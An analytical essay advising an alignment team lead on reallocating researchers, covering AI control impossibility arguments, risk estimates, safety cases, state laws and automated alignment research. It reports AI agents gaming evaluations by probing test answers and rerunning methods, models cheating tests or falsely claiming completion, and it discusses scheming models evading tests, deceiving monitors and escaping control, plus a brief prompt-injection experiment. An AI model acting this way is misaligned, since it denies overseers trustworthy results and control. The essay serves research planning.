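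Ellen is right that a practical impossibility would justify drastic action. But whether something is impossible in practice depends on quantities. He says the question is whether the control people can achieve exceeds the control they need, and he measures neither. He also leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity, so readers can't check that the contradiction follows. The commenter's examples don't settle the matter either. They show that restraint can last for centuries among people, but nobody knows how long it would last among machines that copy themselves.

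The argument also concerns a different period from the team's work. Ellen's "long term" means decades to centuries, and he cites Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. The team is trying to control the first systems more capable than people. If those systems stayed under control for 30 years, people could use the time to decide whether to let machines run their own factories. Ellen's argument would then be a reason to forbid self-sufficient machinery, and the ten researchers could continue their work.

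### Großmann's three claims

Großmann claims that alignment isn't well defined, that it isn't solvable even when defined, and that solving it wouldn't be enough to keep society safe.

He supports the first claim by arguing that values differ between people, change over time and may change because of AI itself. For example, people who grow used to AI agents may come to accept agents that act more independently. The agents would then satisfy values they had helped to create. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to align AI with "human values". It matters much less to the lead's team, which works towards narrow targets such as admitting mistakes, because Großmann accepts that people can specify such targets.

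The claim that alignment isn't solvable rests partly on the hardness results and partly on the failures of current methods. Großmann cites a proof that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Like the proof about verifiers, it involves models constructed for the purpose. The three people who build monitors have more reason to worry about an experiment he cites on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Classifiers meant to detect these attacks did little better than chance when the attacker manipulated the context.

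He also argues that rare failures add up. If a model fails once in ten million conversations and people hold a billion conversations with it every day, it fails 100 times a day. A developer needs a different limit for each kind of failure, because a hundred rude answers a day would be a nuisance, but a single successful attempt to escape human control could be irreversible.

One proposal Großmann discusses, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a numerical guarantee. He objects that the guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate enough. Engineers who certify bridges also rely on the accuracy of their models of wind and steel, but they have tested those models for a long time. Nobody has a comparable model of how people will use an AI system.

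His title is much stronger than his argument. He uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. He grants that narrow problems may be solvable, and that alignment research often gives useful insight into how models fail.

Großmann's most useful claim for the lead is that alignment isn't sufficient, because aligned systems can form a harmful group. He cites an experiment with models trained to follow written ethical principles. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on the ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. Even if his claim is true, aligned models could still be necessary. The claim also gives the lead another premise for the list, "a model that is safe alone is safe in a group", which the test designers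 could start checking within a week.

A forum post, *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, takes a similar position and compares a solution to alignment with a paper called "How to Achieve Permanent Marital Bliss". If alignment needs continuing work, as a marriage does, rather than a one-time proof, the lead should ask how much each year of work reduces the risk instead of whether alignment is solvable. Many researchers already think in those terms. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

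The rules the lead wrote beforehand call for a limited change. The team continues because nobody has shown that the first systems more capable than people are uncontrollable. The three test designers can't certify every possible system, but besides estimating failure rates, they can now work on systems built to be easy to verify. The lead also replaces the premise "alignment is solvable" with several narrower ones, because it could be false in one sense and true in another.

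### Who can do the checking

These checks don't require a top alignment researcher. A logician can tell whether a theorem applies to a test plan, and a philosopher can tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Melo and his colleagues work at an aeronautics institute in Brazil, and Gumbau Mezquita works at a Spanish university.

Ben Garfinkel did one of the best-known checks while working on AI governance and long-term strategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) called for measured scepticism about the importance of AI risk. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, later interviewed him about the classic arguments for that risk. According to its summary, those arguments had motivated millions of dollars of spending and many career changes, and Garfinkel thought they had received too little scrutiny for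 that level of investment. He still supported expanding the field.

The interview changed some people's estimates. One listener lowered the chance they gave to a sudden takeoff this century, with AI advancing dramatically in under six months, from 10–30 per cent to 5–20 per cent. Others defended the classic arguments, and one wrote that they were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally. Garfinkel's time came out of governance research, so the field lost no alignment experiments.

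Joe Carlsmith used a more structured method when he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy. In a 2021 report he split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, roughly that:

- people will be able to build advanced AI agents;
- they will have strong incentives to do so;
- aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive;
- some misaligned agents will seek power in ways that do great damage;
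- they will end up disempowering humanity;
- this will be an existential catastrophe.

He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. According to a summary of the report, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, the result was about 5 per cent. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews and published a dozen, including several by philosophers and one by an academic computer scientist. It also paid for forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Giving each premise its own probability made disagreements easy to find. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the six premises 55, 80, 50, 40, 50 and 80 per cent, for a product of 3.5 per cent, and explained that he was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact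 failures. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he then revised to about 4.

Nate Soares, who put the risk above 77 per cent, objected to the method. Carlsmith's structure treats catastrophe as needing many steps, whereas Soares thought survival does. If survival needed six things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance given the others, the chance of survival would be 26 per cent and the chance of catastrophe 74 per cent. The lead should therefore write out the premises in both directions. The chain of four conditions that gave a theory one chance in sixteen has the same weakness, because adding another step always lowers the result.

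Philosophers can also check a single premise in depth. Many arguments for AI risk assume *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), who had also been one of Carlsmith's reviewers, examined the leading defences of this idea and concluded that none establishes a version strong enough to support those arguments. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to mathematical results that seemed to prove the idea, including a result Soares co-wrote. If Thorstad is right, the conclusion could still be true, but people who rely on it need a better argument.

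A funder can get many people to check its premises at once by holding a contest. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for essays that could influence its views on how soon transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 submissions and gave six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

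The essay prizes come to about $1,700 per submission, not counting the judges' and entrants' time. If each entry took two weeks to write, the entrants did about five years of work in total, most of it unpaid. They could choose their own topics, though, and few would otherwise have been leading alignment research.

Quintin Pope won one of the two first prizes for arguing that evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn. Soares's case relies partly on the comparison with evolution, so the essay bears directly on whether the team's methods will stop working. A lead could give it to the two checkers on their first morning. But Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning entries and that other judges could reasonably have chosen different winners.

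### How checks fail

When someone asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, a staff member replied that even the judges hadn't changed their minds much as a group. Their views may already have been sound. But the contest's stated aim was to find considerations that *could* influence those views, which doesn't specify what anyone would do differently after reading a convincing entry. A funder could fix this by announcing, for example, that it would move a tenth of next year's grants elsewhere if the judges' average estimate of some risk fell by half.

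Other checks never end. Garfinkel's interview came out about a year after he recorded it. He had been writing up more of his argument, but a commenter on *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* didn't know whether he was still working on it. *A long reply* had to respond to a conversation, and it notes that an interview suits close criticism less well than a formal article does. The lead should ask for a written result by the end date, even if it has gaps, because outsiders can criticise an incomplete document only if they can see it.

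The difficulty with Landry's argument is different: it is hard to find qualified people to examine it. Ellen tried more than ten times to summarise it, and compared some of the responses to colleagues wiping a mathematician's axioms off the board and writing in their own. He also points out that experts have taken years to accept impossibility results that conflicted with their field's aims, and that Hilbert never accepted Gödel's. But someone with a worthless proof could say the same, so the lead can't judge an argument by its poor reception.

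Open Philanthropy faced this difficulty too. Schukraft worried that most entries would come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and that the judges might miss an excellent point by an outsider who wrote in an unfamiliar style. The organisation considered bringing in outside judges but decided against it.

A lead who receives an argument like Landry's can ask its author for a numbered list of premises and steps, then pay two qualified strangers to spend three days each looking for the first step that doesn't follow. If they find one, the author can repair it or give up; otherwise, the argument is worth a full six-week check. The six days of reading add up to 1.2 person-weeks, a tenth of the work in the full check.

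## Steering AI without top researchers

Few of the premise checks needed a top alignment researcher, and much work on *steering* doesn't need one either. Steering means influencing how AI development goes, or how models behave, without first having a full theory of alignment. The more of this work other people or machines can do, the less the field loses when a top researcher stops doing it. In the earlier estimate, raising the share of the work that others would do from 40 to 70 per cent halved the loss. The lead can try to raise that share before anyone moves.

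### Dividing the work among more people

McAleese suggested in 2022 that many moderately talented researchers might match a few exceptional ones if a field breaks a hard problem into subproblems. That would avoid the problem Soares complains about, that every leader starts a new line of research, because researchers don't have to share anyone's vision of the whole to solve a subproblem.

The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adopted this approach in 2025. The team starts with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and looks for the steps that nobody can yet justify. It then turns those gaps into questions for established fields, such as theoretical computer science, and funds researchers in those fields who aren't yet working on alignment.

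*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), by a member of the team, does this for debate between AI systems. Its top-level claim is that a model trained through debate is safe to use on some range of problems. This is true only if honesty is the winning strategy, training leads the model to that strategy, and the model stays safe when people ask it thousands of questions.

Complexity theorists can study whether honesty is the winning strategy in debate. One known obstacle is that a dishonest debater may build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in any reasonable time. Learning theorists can study whether training reaches the winning strategy, since a model might prevent this by never trying the behaviour that training would reward. Interpretability researchers can search for inputs that make an apparently well-behaved model misbehave, and they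 don't need to understand debate to do so.

The AISI team thinks that most of its open questions are separate enough for people to work on in parallel, and that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists. A hypothetical project with five necessary parts shows the advantage of having more people. If one group attempts each part and has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. If two independent groups attempt each part, the chance rises to 96 per cent for each part and about 82 per cent for all five.

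But if there is a 50 per cent chance that the safety case needs a sixth part that nobody has thought of, the 82 per cent falls to 41. Hiring more groups to work on the other five parts hardly helps; someone has to notice that the sixth part is missing.

The parts can also fail to fit together even when each is correct. Suppose one group proves that a model answers honestly 99.9 per cent of the time, and another designs a review process that can tolerate one dishonest answer in a thousand. The second group has assumed that dishonest answers occur at random. But a capable model might be able to choose when to be dishonest, and lie only when asked whether its successor is safe to release. The AISI team describes this weakness in the kind of guarantee it prefers.

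Work is easy to share out when someone can state each problem precisely and check a solution without knowing the rest of the plan. Proving a theorem about debate and building a monitor for a specified kind of misbehaviour both fit this description. It is much harder to share out decisions about what "honest" should mean, which failures matter most, or whether the finished parts add up to a safe system. The AISI team acknowledges that dependencies between areas are often hard to spot, so people choose problems that are appealing in theory or tractable in practice, a tendency Wentworth also described.

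Some ideas also need researchers to talk often. Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with experiments, gives an example from its own researchers' work. Developers might use learning theory to work out when in training they can best influence a model's behaviour, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on supervising AI might show them what to aim for. If researchers in the two fields work in different organisations and share ideas every six months, they get only six exchanges in three years.

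Dividing the work reduces the time a top researcher must spend leading it, but the work still needs one. For example, one of the team's two strongest people might spend three months writing a safety case with twelve parts, each of which would keep a competent specialist busy for a year. She could then spend most of her time on foundations, as long as she came back regularly to check whether the parts still fitted together.

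### Steering by law

Laws can change what developers do before anyone has solved alignment, and they rely on lawyers, auditors, security specialists and civil servants. Three American states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis of a de facto national standard.

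California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report serious incidents and publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers.

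| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

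A conventional auditor can check whether a company held the meetings and signed the forms its framework promised, but other parts of the job need technical skill. For example, companies must report when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone has to go through the model's logs to tell deception from an ordinary bug. The company has only 72 hours to report once it has good reason to think an incident has occurred.

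The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* therefore calls for auditors with experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It also lets a company restrict auditors' note-taking and make them work on its premises. Auditors who can't take the evidence away have to know what to look for while they are there. As Irwin reported, too few people have these skills.

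Auditors need people who can judge a test, and more people can do that than can start a new line of research. The lead's three test designers would be strong candidates. If ten companies each needed four specialists for three months a year, the audits would take up the equivalent of ten full-time specialists, and some of those people would come from teams like this one. The law could therefore make ordinary experimenters harder to replace just as the lead is trying to release them.

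An audit can't make up for a missing method. The Illinois auditor checks a company against the law and the company's own framework. If the company commits in that framework to a particular test for deception and runs it on every model, the auditor can report full compliance even if the test doesn't detect deception in very capable models. The penalties are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so bad publicity will probably deter companies more than the fine. The audits also don't start until 2028, which is too late if the deadline is two years away or less.

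Law can also make foundational work more valuable. One of the four conditions described earlier is that developers use a theory once researchers have found it. If a legal duty to explain and follow a safety framework raised the probability of this from 50 to 75 per cent, the chance that all four conditions hold would rise from about 6 per cent to about 9 per cent.

### What AI agents can already do

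AI agents could take over more of a departing researcher's work than any auditor could. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

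The agents also cheated. For example, they worked out correct test answers by changing one answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, bias and agreeing with users who are wrong. They also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to devise a method. These people worked on seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The human researchers cost $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4 in model usage fees.

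The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Their most ambitious trial resembles the plan of using each generation of models to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit limited to the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

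The two studies reached different conclusions about how much guidance agents need. Wen and colleagues found that agents made faster progress when each was assigned a different starting direction, because otherwise they converged on a few popular ideas. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and had agents survey the literature first. They compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and found no benefit from the human ideas. Even giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help.

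But in both studies, people had chosen the problem and built a way to score the answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing the tests. On the lead's team, agents could probably do much of the work of the four people who train models to admit mistakes, if the test designers can supply a measure of honesty that agents can't cheat.

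### How proofs filter out false progress

Many alignment questions have no such score. Resolution argues that theory can help because it gives people a second way to reject bad results. An agent might produce an experiment that seems to support a method. If someone can prove that the method fails even in a simplified setting, nobody needs to run more experiments on it. Experiments can also show that a theorem's assumptions don't hold for real models.

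An invented example shows how much a second filter could add. Suppose agents produce 1,000 promising results, of which only 50 are right. Experiments pass 90 per cent of the right results and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 45 right and 95 wrong, so a surviving result has a 32 per cent chance of being right. Attempts at a proof then pass 80 per cent of the remaining right results and 2 per cent of the remaining wrong ones. That leaves 36 right and about 2 wrong, which raises the chance to 95 per cent.

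Resolution's slogan is "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Mathematics provides some evidence that AI can supply the proofs. Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026 AI disproved the conjecture, and AI systems have since settled more famous problems. AI may soon cut the time theorists need to find out whether a conjecture is true from months to days.

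But Erdős had already stated his question precisely, and mathematicians could check the answer. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models aren't yet as good as the best researchers at judging which theorems to prove. It also says its theorems will probably describe simplified settings, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt about real systems.

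A bad definition can let wrong results past both filters. In the example, suppose 20 of the 95 wrong results survived the experiments because the experimenters and the theorists both defined honesty as never stating a falsehood. A model that misleads people by leaving things out would pass the experiments and satisfy the theorem. About 22 wrong results would then survive alongside the 36 right ones, and the chance that a surviving result is right would fall from 95 per cent to just over 60 per cent.

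### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They are not hostile to automation. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, leads Resolution, which cites the paper and isn't confident that automation will work in time.

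They start by distinguishing *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Two examples are deciding how much can be learned about a more capable model from a test on today's models, and combining many uncertain results into a single estimate of the chance that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

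People make mistakes on these tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists dropped the idea only after later experiments and theoretical work. An alignment team that wrongly declares a model safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research by AI agents to be harder to catch than errors in human research, partly because of how developers train the agents. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice. Suppose reviewers catch nine out of ten coding errors but only one in ten false assumptions. After enough training, the agents will make few coding errors, and most of the remaining errors will be false assumptions, which reviewers usually miss.

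Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model under test that someone is checking it for deception. Later, agents may use arguments that people can't follow. They will also produce far more research than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

The last problem is that agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong together. Suppose such agents write ten papers, each reporting a different test for scheming, and a model passes all ten tests. A safe model always passes, while a scheming one has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each test. If the initial probability that the model is scheming was 50 per cent, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that lets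 a scheming model pass every test, even when each test is carried out correctly. The probability that the model is scheming is then about 9 per cent, over 90 times higher.

Another 90 papers with the same assumption would leave the figure at about 9 per cent. If checking the assumption halved the chance that it is false, the figure would fall to about 5 per cent. Agents can write the 90 papers very cheaply, but someone has to notice the shared assumption and realise that it needs checking.

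Bowkis and colleagues support some of this with developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 per cent of the time. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their central claim, that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research, is mostly a prediction. They propose testing it by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. The lead could run a small version of this test in a few weeks.

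They also doubt that dividing the work will solve the problem. People could split a fuzzy task into parts and judge each separately, but some parts would still be fuzzy, and current methods for combining the answers don't handle shared errors well. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

### Whether judgement becomes the bottleneck

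Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing, among the tasks that are hard to supervise. A bad choice of question is especially hard to detect because the answer can still be correct. For example, agents might cut the rate of false statements on an honesty benchmark to zero, with sound code and reproducible results. If the real danger is a model that answers the benchmark honestly and lies only about its own plans, the agents have wasted their time, but a reviewer could check every line of their work without finding a mistake.

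Wen and colleagues are less sure that AI needs good judgement. If agents can try a hundred directions with few resources, the directions may only need to differ from one another, and nobody has to guess which will succeed. Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas didn't help supports this view. But trying many directions works only when a score shows which attempt succeeded, so a person still has to decide what to score.

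Agents are improving at parts of this work. In *Import AI 461*, Clark describes a benchmark of 82 research tasks that are straightforward for people. In one, an agent reads the records of five failed rounds of tuning and has to recommend giving up. The best system tested, based on Claude Opus 4.7, scored 68.3 per cent overall. Such skills are useful in an assistant, but recognising a dead end after five failures is easier than choosing the right question. In METR's more recent test, which is closer to what a top researcher does, models designed evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful.

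Suppose the lead's team has two top researchers and eight other people, and each study takes one day of a top researcher's judgement and nine person-days of work by the others. The eight can finish about 0.9 studies a day. One top researcher can guide up to one study a day, so the team's output doesn't fall if the second moves to theory.

If agents make the nine days of work ten times faster, the eight people could complete almost nine studies a day, but the two top researchers can guide only two a day between them. Losing one of them would then halve output. The other would still guide one study a day, slightly more than the whole team completed before automation, so the lead might not notice the loss.

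Automation therefore makes people who can carry out experiments less scarce, so progress depends more on the judgement of top researchers. It also frees up time for some of those researchers. Someone who spends four days a week running her own experiments and one day choosing them could have agents run the experiments and spend those four days on foundational work, without leaving her team. Wen and colleagues hope for something similar, because well-specified problems take up time that researchers could spend on vaguer, riskier ones.

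The bottleneck will disappear if agents learn to choose good questions, but nobody knows when that will happen. Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 454* that such agents would remove the only meaningful role people had in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Agents also need computing power, which may be as scarce as people. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that initially gives 50 per cent of its compute to making models more capable, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research. Giving more to safety means giving less to capabilities or customers. Developers may also not share their strongest models with outside teams that lack good security.

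Before moving one of the two top researchers, the lead can test how much the team depends on her judgement. For a month, she and her colleagues separately list the questions they think the team should study next, and the colleagues may use as many agents as they like. Outside researchers then rank the questions without knowing who proposed them. If hers rank no higher than the others, the team can spare her more easily than the lead thought. If hers rank clearly higher, the lead could have her spend part of the week on foundational work and the rest choosing the team's questions.

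## Deciding how many researchers to move

How many researchers the lead should move depends on what they would do, not just on which ones the team could spare. A study of a single premise is worth running if it will probably save more work than it takes. A theory programme competes with experiments for the same people for years, so the lead has to compare what one more person would add to each.

### When a study of a premise pays

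The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, minus the cost of learning it. Suppose a couple about to buy a house can pay £500 for a survey. There is a 10 per cent chance that the roof is rotten, the surveyor would notice the rot four times out of five, and walking away would then save the couple £20,000. The survey saves them 0.1 × 0.8 × £20,000 = £1,600 on average, so it is worth £1,100 after the fee.

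For a research premise the calculation needs one more factor, because people may ignore the result:

gain = *q* × *d* × *a* × *E*

Here *q* is the chance that the premise is false, *d* is the chance that the study shows it's false if it is, *a* is the chance that people then act on the finding, and *E* is the later work this saves, in researcher-years.

The values in this example are invented. All ten people spend a year studying a premise that 300 researchers across the field would otherwise rely on for two years after the study ends, so *E* is 600 researcher-years. If the premise is false, the study has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it, and there is then a 50 per cent chance that people act on the finding. The gain is *q* × 0.3 × 0.5 × 600, or 90 times *q*, in researcher-years. Moving all ten for a year loses an estimated 6.75 researcher-years of direct work, so the study breaks even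 if the premise has a 7.5 per cent chance of being false.

This calculation counts everyone's year equally. If a top researcher's year were worth three ordinary ones, and top researchers would have done all the lost work, the break-even chance would rise to 22.5 per cent. But the two top researchers on this team account for only 2.25 of the 6.75 lost years, so the loss would equal 11.25 ordinary years and the break-even chance would be 12.5 per cent.

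A quick check is justified at a much lower level of doubt. Two people working for three months use half a researcher-year. Even with only a 10 per cent chance of exposing a false premise, the check breaks even when *q* is about 1.7 per cent. A lead who thinks a premise has a 5 per cent chance of being false should therefore order the quick check but not the year-long study.

The year-long study is worthwhile only because so many people outside the team rely on the premise. If only the ten relied on it for those two years, *E* would be 20, and the study would save at most 3 researcher-years, even if the premise were certainly false. The study also can't save work done while it is running. If the 300 researchers would drop the premise two years from now anyway, a year-long study could save only the second year's work, and the break-even chance would double to 15 per cent.

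The lead can also easily overestimate how readily people act on a finding. Open Philanthropy's essay contest hardly changed its judges' views. If *a* were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the premise would need a 37.5 per cent chance of being false. The lead can raise *a* by asking other teams, before the study starts, what finding would make them stop.

The formula still leaves out false alarms, in which a study condemns a true premise and people abandon useful work. Let *f* be the chance of this when the premise is true, and suppose that abandoning good work loses as many researcher-years as abandoning bad work saves. Then:

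gain = *a* × *E* × (*q* × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *f*)

If *q* is 10 per cent and false alarms never happen, the gain is 9 researcher-years. A 1 per cent chance of a false alarm cuts this by 2.7, to 6.3, which is less than the study uses. Such a small error rate matters because the premise is nine times as likely to be true as false.

Quick checks are even more vulnerable, since they catch fewer false premises. With the same 1 per cent, the three-month check gains only 0.3 researcher-years, less than the 0.5 it takes, and nearly half of its alarms are false. If outside reviewers confirm nine in ten of the correct alarms but only one in ten of the false ones, the gain rises to about 2.4 researcher-years. So the lead should let a quick check trigger a review but never end a programme by itself.

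### Kitcher's model of divided labour

Philosophers of science have a model for the longer-term choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use it. They never find the structure, because only the toy models would have revealed it.

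Kitcher gave each method a *return function*, the chance that it delivers an answer when *n* people work on it. One version is

*p*(*n*) = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the ceiling that the chance approaches with unlimited people, and *k* controls how fast it gets there. With a ceiling of 0.6 and *k* of 0.3, one person has a 16 per cent chance of success, two have 27 per cent and ten have 57 per cent. Each extra person adds less than the one before.

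To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. If they also have the same *k*, the best number of people to put on the more promising method, out of *N*, is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Splitting the group is best when ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This is more likely when the group is large, when each person makes a big difference, or when the methods have similar prospects. With ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and a *k* of 0.3, a group of ten does best with about six people on the better method and four on the other, while a group of two does best with both people on the better method.

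This also means that a researcher can sensibly work on an approach she thinks is inferior. Kitcher's examples include the few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when there seemed to be rigorous proofs that nothing could move continents.

### A split for ten people

Direct and foundational work could both succeed, so the lead can drop Kitcher's simplification and treat them as independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *n* people on direct work have a 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3*n*)) chance of success before the deadline, and *m* people on foundations have a 0.3(1 − e^(−0.5*m*)) chance. Foundational work has the lower ceiling, but its first few people bring it closer to that ceiling than the same number would bring direct work to its own.

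If three people move, direct work has a 0.527 chance of succeeding and foundational work has a 0.233 chance. The chance that both fail is 0.473 × 0.767 = 0.363, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.637.

| People moved | Direct work succeeds | Foundational work succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.118 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0.546 | 0.190 | 0.632 |
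| 3 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.637 |
| 4 | 0.501 | 0.259 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.613 |

Moving one researcher adds about four percentage points, a second adds two more, and a third adds half a point. Moving a fourth slightly reduces the gain. Moving two, three or four people gives nearly the same result, so the lead should save any long debate for the choice between moving two and moving nobody.

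Experimenters may be slow at theory. If their rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5, moving three is still best, because the first two get less done, which leaves more for the third to add. But the gain over moving nobody falls from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1. So the pivot penalty makes the move less valuable but isn't necessarily a reason to move fewer people.

Kitcher's other return function rises slowly at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. If foundational work followed that curve and needed six people to reach its maximum 30 per cent chance of success, one theorist would have a 2 per cent chance. Moving one person would lower the team's overall chance from 57.0 to 56.9 per cent, while moving five would raise it to 61.4 per cent. A lead who moved one person as a trial and stopped after seeing no benefit would not find out whether moving five would help.

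### Why researchers may not reach the best split by themselves

The lead can assign people, but nobody assigns researchers across the whole field, so there *n* and *m* depend on what individuals choose. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out that there is no reason to expect these choices to add up to the best result for society.

Suppose the ten people choose for themselves, and each picks the work on which one person alone is more likely to succeed. That chance is 16 per cent for direct work and 12 per cent for foundational analysis, so all ten choose direct work and the overall chance of success stays at 57.0 per cent.

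Kitcher compared such high-minded people with ruthless egoists who each want a prize that goes by lot to one member of the winning group. With all ten on direct work, each has a 5.7 per cent chance of the prize, while the first to leave for foundations has an 11.8 per cent chance. A second and a third also gain by leaving, but a fourth would lose, so the egoists stop at three, which happens to be the best split. When both methods respond quickly to effort, about *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) people work on the better method in Kitcher's model, or 6.7 out of ten here.

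Ambition won't draw researchers to foundational work if that work needs a critical mass. With the slow-starting curve, the first egoist to leave would have a 2.2 per cent chance of the prize instead of 5.7 per cent, so nobody goes. Kitcher's remedy was for a laboratory director to switch and take the staff along. The lead can do the same, and may have to, because even if five people moved together, each would have a slightly worse chance of the prize than before.

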